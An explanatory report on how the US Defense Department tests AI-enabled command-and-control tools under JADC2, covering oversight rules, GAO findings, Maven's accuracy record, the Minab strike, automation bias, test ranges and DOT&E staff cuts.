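# Testing AI-enabled command and control under JADC2

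## What JADC2 is and who must test its AI

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a US Department of Defense effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services through shared data. It covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, set out the goals in 2019 and renamed the effort Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) in 2023 to stress data sharing with allies. The department also wants artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the incoming data and help commanders decide what to do.

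JADC2 grew out of a long habit of buying systems that did not work well together, even if they worked well alone. *Battle Management* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives the example of the F-22 and F-35 fighter aircraft, which could not share information, partly because each came with its own communication system. Each military department now has its own contribution to JADC2: the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch. A cross-functional team has coordinated them since January 2020. Its chairs come from the Joint Staff and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs JADC2 experiments and issues guidance on testing AI.

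### From the swivel chair to the decision aid

Suppose a satellite photographs what may be a mobile missile launcher. In an operations center today, the image arrives on one screen, radar tracks on a second, and the positions of friendly ships on a third. An analyst reads all three and types the relevant parts into another system. The military calls this "swivel chair" analysis (GAO, *Defense Command and Control*, 2025). Analysts still work this way because the source systems use different formats and hold data at different levels of classification.

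Under JADC2 a shared data layer would let each system read the others' data directly. CDAO officials told GAO that they do not plan a single repository, so the layer has to connect data that stay where they are. AI can then work on the combined data in several steps:

1. A computer-vision model scans the image and marks the object as a probable launcher.
2. Tracking software matches the object to radar and other reports, and follows it as it moves.
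3. A decision aid, meaning software that proposes or ranks choices for a human to approve, places the launcher on a list of targets in order of priority.
4. The aid compares the weapons within reach and proposes one, for example a missile on a nearby ship.
5. An officer approves or rejects the proposal, and software helps to monitor the result.

An analyst who copies data by hand from one system to another is slow, but reads each item and may notice that a reported launcher is actually a fuel truck. When the systems are connected, the first person to look closely may be the officer whose approval the software needs to proceed.

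Parts of this already exist in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that offers computer-vision detections, target management and AI-enabled planning, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that US forces use it in all combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world.

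### JADC2 as a concept

The Pentagon first promoted JADC2 as connecting every sensor to every shooter, an idea that a senior Air Force official told GAO is now largely seen as unrealistic. In later briefings, the cross-functional team called JADC2 a warfighting function. It is not a system that anyone can buy, and the team's list of what it was not included a program of record with cost, schedule and performance benchmarks, and a concept with one defined end-state. In October 2024, the team completed a requirements document with 12 functions that JADC2 systems should perform, including tracking targets across domains and selecting the best course of action.

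The distinction matters because the testing rules apply to acquired systems and the programs that buy them. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system and a few that it obtains by other routes, such as missile defense. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads an independent office that Congress created, publishes an oversight list of such systems. Programs that meet the legal definition of a major defense program go on the list, and DOT&E can add others because of their cost, congressional or Pentagon interest, or their importance in combat. A listed program cannot start operational testing until DOT&E approves the test plan. DOT&E then reports on the program to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

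Because JADC2 is a concept, it has no program manager to submit a test plan and no benchmarks for a test to use. The Pentagon nonetheless requested over $1.4 billion for JADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025. The Air Force's battle management system or a Navy network can go on the oversight list, but there is no obvious way to add JADC2 as a whole.

### The GAO audit and the Inspector General's evaluation

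GAO audited the whole JADC2 effort between December 2022 and April 2025. Its auditors read classified and unclassified plans, compared the cross-functional team's briefings from 2020 to 2024, and met officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. They examined how the effort was managed and did not measure how well any AI tool performed.

GAO's main finding was that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding JADC2 investments or tracking progress. The cross-functional team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several technical references, but officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to JADC2. Air Force officials and some command officials told GAO that the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. This is a problem for testers as well as budget planners, because a test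 of JADC2 would need an agreed measure of success.

GAO was more positive about the experiments. CDAO holds a Global Information Dominance Experiment about every three months, using live data on operational networks, and had held twelve by the time of the audit. US Central Command reported that after adopting tools from one of these experiments, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own series, processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise the figure to 5,000. These figures come from the military and measure only the number of targets. GAO gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the additional targets were the right ones.

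The organizers of these experiments often recorded lessons but did not share them widely. Officials at the XVIII Airborne Corps said that other units would struggle to copy their method without written guidelines. GAO warned that units could spend time on problems that others had already solved.

Classification was another obstacle, because command and control data can reveal where forces are and how the United States obtained its intelligence, and much of it is highly classified. Military departments can classify their data but lack the authority to arrange the transfers between classification levels that JADC2 needs. Officials blamed this for some of the longest delays in sharing. They also described a database that is critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom but is marked as closed to all foreigners. The officials GAO met knew of nobody working on classification problems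 or several other obstacles. JADC2's leaders said that solving them was "beyond their purview." GAO partly agreed, because changing classification policy requires more senior officials than the cross-functional team can call on.

Three months later, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) reached a compatible result on a narrower question, information sharing with allies, which is one of JADC2's five lines of effort. It found some progress, but the Pentagon was still sharing classified information over separate networks instead of one integrated network. The Air Force was developing an architecture to connect them, but had not clearly defined what the first usable release or the finished version had to do, so testers cannot say whether the work is finished.

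The Pentagon's response to the two reviews has been uneven. During the Inspector General's evaluation, it approved a previously missing process for assessing the risk of connecting networks, which closed that recommendation. Officials agreed to the remaining ones but had not yet carried them out. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to share lessons from experiments and to identify and address the main obstacles. It partly accepted a third, to create a framework for measuring progress, and said its existing process for managing groups of related programs would supply the information once that process matured. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open, with no confirmed action.

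On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan," according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The plan was to include an assessment of whether JADC2 should have a single program manager with clear accountability for results. This partly addresses GAO's first concern, but studying the option is still far from having a working framework.

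### Kinds of testing

Several terms recur in this field, and the launcher example can illustrate all of them.

Engineers do **developmental testing** while they are still building the system, to find faults and compare the system with its specification. They might run the computer-vision model on thousands of stored images and count the launchers it misses and the trucks it mistakes for launchers.

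In **operational testing**, typical military users operate the system under realistic combat conditions. Staff officers would use the decision aid while an opposing force jams their links and sets out decoys. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would help run or maintain the system in real operations. The test mainly measures whether the unit equipped with the aid can carry out its mission, so even a good model can fail if it confuses its users.

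**Verification** means checking whether the developers built what the specification describes. If the specification rules out any weapon that cannot reach the target, testers look for cases where the aid proposes one anyway. **Validation** means checking whether what they built suits its intended use. If the specification assumes launchers stay parked for an hour, an aid could meet it fully and still be useless against crews who move after ten minutes. The Pentagon's instruction defines both words only for models and simulations, although officials also apply them to AI.

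**Assurance** is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what it should within acceptable risk. Both kinds of testing contribute to it, as do records of how the aid performs in use.

### Division of responsibilities

The instruction and its companion for AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on the same day in December 2024. Together they assign the main duties as follows.

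| Office | Main duties for an AI-enabled system |
|---|---|
| DOT&E | Selects programs for operational-test oversight, approves their test strategies and plans, and reports on them independently |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Selects programs for developmental-test oversight, approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programs, and advises decision-makers on the others |
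| CDAO | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI, sets policy on testable requirements, and coordinates common test tools |
| Operational test agencies, one in each military department | Plan and run operational tests, withhold independent test data from developers, and report to their service chief |
| Program managers | Charter the test team, budget time and money for testing, and give testers access to training data and model specifications |

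CDAO has the most AI expertise in its remit, but these documents give it no power to stop a program whose tests are poor. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. CSIS lists generative AI among Maven's functions, so the manual does not fully cover Maven, the most widely used decision aid.

Later reorganizations changed the reporting lines more than the formal duties. In August 2025 Feinberg moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the memo was meant to preserve the office's statutory responsibilities, but calls the move "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led CDAO's predecessor,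 said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. CDAO's acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office move faster.

CDAO has also had trouble with the duties it kept. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorized posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete that April, according to a GAO report covered by Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The manual makes CDAO responsible for guidance on how to show that AI systems follow that plan.

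In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September, and moved its administration and oversight to a CDAO program office. CDAO therefore manages the Pentagon's main decision aid and also writes the guidance for testing such aids. The under secretary above CDAO oversees developmental testing. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* also puts that under secretary in charge of a group of offices that includes the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges. This arrangement may well get tools from the laboratory to command posts faster, but it also means an independent judgment of Maven has to come from DOT&E or an operational test agency.

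Maven's role is still unsettled, so testers do not yet know what they would have to judge. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and one for command and control are "fundamentally different things," and that program status could in theory move Maven toward the second. A test designed for a tool that suggests targets for human review would not be enough for a tool that commanders use to direct strikes.

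### Testing the network as a whole

The rules require testers to look beyond a single program. The Department of Defense instruction requires initial operational testing to include end-to-end tests with all the related systems needed to use the capability. Test agencies must also evaluate interoperability across the system of systems, a group of separately built systems that together do something none could do alone. A program that exchanges data outside its own part of the Pentagon needs a certificate from the Joint Interoperability Test Command before it fields a new capability or an upgrade.

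Each of these duties covers one program and the systems it connects to. The manager of the decision aid must arrange tests with the satellite feed and the ship that fires the missile, and the ship's program manager has a similar duty for the systems connected to the ship. Neither has to determine whether the satellite, the data layer, the aid and the ship produce sound decisions together while other services' units and other AI tools draw on the same data. The responsibilities sections of the instruction and the manual do not assign that question to DOT&E, the under secretary or CDAO either. The Joint Staff oversees JADC2's implementation, which is different from testing it. CDAO's experiments come closest to such a test in practice, but CDAO runs them to develop and improve tools, and they do not replace an independent test.

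DOT&E could fill part of the gap by placing more of the component programs on its list and comparing their test results. A single JADC2 program manager would do more, because that person could submit a test plan for the whole network and answer for the results. Feinberg's memo left that decision to the acceleration plan. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a Pentagon official would say only that the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options."

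## Why AI decision aids on shared networks are hard to test

An operational test traditionally happens once, near the end of development, before the service fields the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call this "test now, deploy forever" and argue that generative AI has made it obsolete. Applied to decision aids on shared networks, the argument has four premises:

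1. The model keeps changing, so the version in use soon differs from the version that testers examined.
2. The model's errors depend on the data it receives, and a test may not include the data that cause them.
3. The result depends on the officer who reads the recommendation as well as on the software.
4. Separate tests of connected systems do not show how they behave together.

If all four are true, a good test result applies only to one version of the software, used by one group of people with one set of data and connections. Testing can still be useful, though, and the Pentagon's manual already addresses much of this argument.

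### The procedures in Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI starts from the fact that an AI model takes its logic from patterns in training data, while programmers write the logic of conventional software by hand. Testers therefore need to know which data the model has already seen. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Use | Who has it |
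|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checks how well the model is learning and helps developers adjust its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measures the abilities and limits of the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance on cases that appear in none of the other sets | Testers only |

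The independent set has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and contain examples unlike the training data. For the missile launcher, the first three sets might all consist of desert photographs from one satellite, while the independent set adds snow, decoys and images from a different sensor. A model that has only learned what launchers look like on sand would do well on the first three sets but not on the independent set.

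Testers may first examine the model alone, with measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. If a set of images contains 100 launchers and the model marks 90 objects, 81 of them correctly, its precision is 90% and its recall is 81%. Testers must then examine the model together with the other models, hardware and people in the system. For example, they must consider whether compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer has changed its behavior.

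The manual's questions about the human side cover how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. They also cover whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm.

These procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. They still appear to exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows no change to the manual since its original date of December 9, 2024, although it includes changes to other manuals as recent as July 10, 2026. DOT&E promises in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, so a revision may be coming. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies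 and Guides Change Log* also lists a February 2025 guidebook on AI, but that guidebook covers developmental testing.

The exclusion covers Maven's large language models, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, though testers can still choose to apply the manual's methods to them. According to CSIS, the models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritize targets in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

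### When the model changes

An update can put the results of hundreds of trials in doubt. Suppose testers want to show with 95% confidence that a decision aid errs in under 1% of cases. If its true error rate were exactly 1%, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the testers need 299 trials with no error. If the aid makes one error, they need 473 trials in total.

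Then the developer delivers a new version. It may well be better, but all 299 trials were run on the old one. According to the manual, even retraining on the same data can produce a different model.

When ordinary software changes, testers rerun the old cases and concentrate on whatever the update touched. With an AI model, they cannot easily tell which cases an update affects, because retraining can alter the model's behavior anywhere. Rerunning every case is practical when testing the model alone. A computer can put a new vision model through 299 stored images in minutes, and the guidance in the manuals is to automate as much testing as possible. However, developers who learn which cases failed can tune the next version to pass them, which is one reason to keep adding to the independent test set. Testers also cannot rerun 299 decisions by staff officers in a realistic exercise overnight.

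A commander could instead freeze the tested version, but would then be using an older model while the enemy changes its camouflage and tactics. Freezing may not be possible, either. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. On May 1, 2026, it increased the number of AI vendors authorized on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Evidence about Maven with Claude would be weak evidence about Maven with another company's model, and the Pentagon's policy of fielding new models within 30 days leaves little time to test the new combination.

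Testing has fallen behind fielding even for conventional command software. DOT&E's *Global Command & Control System* reports that the program office for this joint command system fielded a new version in fiscal year 2023 that lacked some capabilities of the version already in use. The version that restored them was not ready for its operational test the next year, and the test slipped by a year. Across all types of weapons and software, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it covered in fiscal 2025, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of these shortfalls included early fielding without an operational test and tested systems that did not represent the fielded ones.

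### Data missing from the test

The best-known public figures on Maven come from evaluations by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) traces these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) reproduces the opening of that report, which describes a 2020 exercise where a program proposed an old tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

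The comparison is out of date, as the Pentagon has changed Maven a great deal since then. It is also hard to interpret, because a single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. The effect of conditions may be its more lasting lesson, since Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Location had a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Testing only in Afghanistan would have greatly overstated how well the models would work in the Philippines.

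Every test samples only some of the conditions an aid will face. Testers can deliberately vary weather, terrain and enemy deception, then tell commanders where to rely on the aid and where not to, so a test that reveals a drop below 30% in bad weather has succeeded. But testers have to think of the important conditions beforehand and then find data for them, which is difficult. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied possible decision aids for ammunition resupply and air planning and concluded that access to data was the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software. Much of the data existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit designed for itself. Testers would need the same data to build a realistic test.

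### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The total reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They found no public accuracy figure for the campaign, and in August 2026 they still treated the 2024 comparison as the latest public data. They also say that nobody inside the program knows how many identifications were correct. That claim is harder for outsiders to verify, since the military could hold classified assessments.

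The most closely studied error shows that a test of image recognition might reveal little. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the review reportedly found several causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). As of October 23, the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI was unresolved.

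Other accounts suggest that people had a chance to prevent the Minab school strike. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In its *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), the Office of Senator Kaine asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should be removed.

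If these accounts are right, the strike could have happened even if the vision model had recognized every building correctly, because the target's record was out of date. To find this fault beforehand, testers would have needed a database as outdated as the real one and staff under similar pressure to ignore its alerts.

There is little evidence that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, but the timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, because other parts of a military campaign can change at the same time.

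### The officer who approves

Military leaders often answer doubts about AI accuracy by saying that a human remains in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." A model with 60% accuracy might be useful if an analyst checks each detection and discards the wrong ones. Testers should therefore judge the human and the machine together, as the manual requires.

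Human review of a machine's recommendations works only if people carry it out. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Patriot was a mature system that had been tested for decades, but the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and crews had learned to trust the output.

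Faster targeting makes each target harder to check. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. At 5,000 a day, the force would receive one target about every 17 seconds. The time each officer has depends on how many share the work, but Maven's main selling point is that it needs fewer officers. In exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, but that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up.

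The Air Force has compared people and machines in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second sprint took place in summer 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, with six companies. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. ExecutiveGov reports that AI from two vendors gave over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour and was about as accurate as humans. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports hallucinations, or false or nonsensical output.

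The 6,000 solutions answer only about 20 problems, so they cannot be counted as 6,000 independent trials. Even a perfect score on 20 independent problems would rule out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The Air Force also said that adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to 90%. A small change can therefore make an earlier test result obsolete.

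The third DASH, in fall 2025, added planners from Canada and the United Kingdom. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force unit that hosted the event, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026). Humans and machines planned airstrikes, rerouted aircraft after damage to a base and defended a disabled ship. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) reports that one AI system produced acceptable plans up to 90% faster than the humans. That figure is a best case for one system, and neither the speed nor the quality of the plans shows how often a tired officer would notice a bad plan.

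A test with a well-trained crew can overstate how the rest of the force will perform. This issue has come up with the Joint Fires Network, which combines targeting data and command applications so that commands and the units below them can plan and carry out strikes together. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) reports that the Air Force set up a joint program office on October 1, 2025 to turn the network from a prototype into a lasting program.

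On April 27, 2026, the Pentagon's Inspector General opened an evaluation of how effectively the department had trained operators to use the Joint Fires Network for targeting and fire control in the Indo-Pacific. The memo announcing it, *Evaluation of the Training for the Joint Fires Network Workforce* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026), contains no findings. DOT&E sent Senate appropriators two reports on the network in fiscal 2025, but its annual report lists only their titles and status.

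### The network as a whole

Suppose each of the five steps in the launcher example, from detecting the object to approving the strike, is right 95% of the time when tested separately. If the errors are independent, all five steps are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵).

Because the steps share data, their errors are unlikely to be independent. One wrong location in the data layer can cause errors in the tracking, the ranking and the choice of weapon in the same case. The whole chain would be right 95% of the time if all the errors fell on the same cases, and 75% of the time if they never overlapped. Testing each step separately cannot show where in this range the true figure lies, and it could be lower still if the steps perform worse on each other's output than on clean test data. Overlap raises the chain's accuracy, but when every step relies on the same wrong record, the later steps agree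 with the earlier ones and the officer sees no sign of trouble.

Some faults appear only when systems are connected. In November 2025, the Air Force ran an experiment called Capstone 2025 with the other services and allies, using Maven and other near-term tools. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* reports that much of the work went into aligning the data that the Marines, Army and Air Force pass to one another within Maven. The participants got a standard type of tactical message into Maven, a basic requirement that testers could easily miss if they tested Maven alone.

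A network can still be tested. DOT&E already assesses the Missile Defense System as a whole, although it consists of seven weapon systems, a worldwide set of sensors and a command-and-control element. JADC2 is harder to test because it has many tasks and each service builds its own part, whereas the Missile Defense System has a fairly well-defined task and is developed by one agency. A full test of JADC2 would also require representative command networks, which DOT&E's *T&E Resources* identifies as a need.

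The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, US Cyber Command's plan to connect separate tools for cyber operations, is a closer comparison. The tools include a data platform, a command system and a training environment. Like JADC2, the architecture is not a program of record, and its components follow different schedules. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports no operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025. Some components had limited tests, but the services continued to field capabilities with insufficient testing, and DOT&E did not have enough data for even a preliminary judgment of whether the architecture works as a whole. The entry does not discuss AI, so these testing problems exist even without models that change every few months.

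Cyber Command has nonetheless begun to organize such a test. DOT&E approved a test strategy for the architecture in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, and the command is making the Joint Interoperability Test Command the lead operational test agency. A network can evidently have a test strategy without being a program of record, as long as someone is responsible for the whole network. Cyber Command is setting up an executive office to take on that responsibility.

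## Whether the Pentagon has the testers and ranges it needs

Even with one person in charge and an approved strategy, testing a JADC2 network requires ranges and enough skilled people to judge the results. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was short of both. The range problems mostly predate the deep cuts Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made to DOT&E's staff in 2025.

### What a kill-chain test requires

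"Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. To test the kill chain in the launcher example, testers might put a full-size replica of the launcher on a desert range, surround it with decoys and fuel trucks, and move it at irregular intervals. An aircraft or satellite photographs the area. The images pass through the data layer and the decision aid to officers at a command post, who pick a ship hundreds of miles away to fire. An opposing team jams the links throughout. The ship cannot fire a real missile in every trial, so when it doesn't, a computer model calculates whether the missile would have hit.

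DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 annual report, describes what the Pentagon still needs for tests like this.

| Requirement | In the launcher test | What DOT&E asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Representative command networks | Carry the image, the target list and the order to fire | Networks that connect sensors to weapons across services and classification levels |
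| Room | Lets the ship, aircraft and launcher operate at realistic distances | More airspace and links between ranges, because modern weapons outrange the space available |
| Simulated threats | Replica launchers, decoys and jammers | More movable replicas with realistic coatings and camouflage, and more types of jammer |
| Validated models | Calculate the missile's flight and the enemy's defenses | A joint model of air defense that covers every service's sensors, weapons and command networks |
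| Instruments | Record where everything was and which signals were present | Consistent data collection on every range, aircraft and weapon |

DOT&E does not rank these needs and gives few costs, so it is hard to tell which would help JADC2 most. The instruments are a good candidate because testers cannot score a decision aid without them. To calculate the aid's precision and recall in a live exercise, testers must know where every launcher, decoy and truck was when the aid made each recommendation.

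Models are the only affordable way to run some tests hundreds of times, but testers first have to compare a model's predictions with real events. According to DOT&E, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Even the Missile Defense System, which DOT&E already assesses as a whole, has no detailed simulation of the full system. Funding for a project to build one ended in fiscal 2024.

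### Connecting the ranges

No single range has the satellite feed, the command post and the ship that a realistic test needs. The Pentagon's core test facilities are spread over 23 sites, so the test has to link several of them. The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) program exists to link these sites. *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC) 101* (Hudgins and Norman, 2023) is a briefing that explains the program to its users.

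JMETC provides two networks. One carries secret data and is always connected under standing security agreements, so its sites can begin a test without negotiating new agreements. The other can carry data at several classification levels while keeping each level separate, and JMETC sets up its links for each event. This second network also connects the Pentagon's cyber ranges, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex*. Common software and data definitions let a real radar at one site and a simulated aircraft at another represent the same target in the same way.

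These connections can make repeated tests much cheaper. Hudgins and Norman report that JMETC supports 905 days of testing a year, counting events that overlap, and that it cut the cost of one set of F-35 data-link tests to 90% below the original plan. A Navy team needed only two days to correct faults in the Aegis combat system and verify the fixes. These are the program's own success stories, but testers would need a two-day cycle if a model changed every month.

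JADC2 is harder to test than most of these examples. Its data sit at several classification levels, so its tests would probably need the network whose links are set up for each event, which takes more preparation. Many of JMETC's regular users check whether systems exchange messages correctly, but a test of a decision aid must also judge whether the resulting decisions are sound. JMETC can carry the data for such a test, but the threats, models and officers have to come from elsewhere.

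The gap was known before the current push for AI. In July 2023, Hudgins and Norman justified JMETC partly by saying that the Pentagon did not adequately test its systems in joint operations or under cyberattack, and lacked good environments for testing systems of systems. DOT&E's *Publications* page lists a workshop on testing AI and autonomy, involving CDAO and three other offices, under November 2023. In March 2026, DOT&E was still calling for JMETC to build out its network so that ranges could work together.

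### Test results for fiscal 2025

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found testing fully adequate in only 16 of its 26 evaluations. It gives no separate figure for AI. The causes of the shortfalls included early fielding, unrepresentative test systems, badly executed tests, inadequate models, too little data, and ranges or instruments that could not provide realistic conditions. DOT&E does not say how many evaluations each cause affected.

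The proportion was similar over the previous nine years, so the 2025 cuts cannot be the main cause of the shortfalls. The cuts came in the last third of the fiscal year, when much of the testing was probably over. Any effect on test quality would show up more clearly in the fiscal 2026 results.

A system can be tested adequately and still perform poorly. DOT&E could judge the operational effectiveness of only 11 systems in fiscal 2025 and found four of them effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The drop could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer successes out of 11 would occur about one time in five. In ten of its 28 system reports, DOT&E did not have enough data for a full assessment of effectiveness, reliability in service or ability to survive attack.

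### The 2025 cuts at DOT&E

Hegseth ordered the reorganization on May 27, 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions at DOT&E in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

An authorized position may be vacant, so these figures do not show how many people were working. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) draws on the same GAO review but gives a starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled. Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* cites a defense official who counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time of the order. It is unclear why the counts differ. By any of these counts, the order removed most of the civilian posts.

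Staffing has since recovered more in some areas than in others. By January 2026, DOT&E's cyber program had nine of its original ten positions and the space and strategic area had nine of 14, but land warfare had only five of 19. The office also closed two directorates, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). One covered networked, space and missile defense systems, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by their titles, these directorates were the parts of DOT&E closest to JADC2 and AI.

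DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the previous four years. Staff cuts were only one possible reason. Some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. DOT&E says some programs left operational-test oversight but stayed on the list for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and vehicles perform under real fire.

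The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight uses a narrower count in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, where the number of programs under operational-test oversight falls from 251 to 152. The reduction came on the day of the confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead DOT&E. There, she declined to promise to keep honoring congressional requests to oversee particular programs. Such requests are one way for a JADC2 component to get onto the oversight list.

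Dropping programs did not fully make up for the lost staff. By GAO's figures, DOT&E had about three programs for each civilian position before the order, almost six right after the cut (using the shorter program list), and nearly four in January 2026. This is a rough measure, since the positions include administrative staff and leave out military staff and contractors.

DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that electronic warfare was one of the areas where expertise was weak. An action officer without that background could easily approve a decision-aid test with jamming that was too mild.

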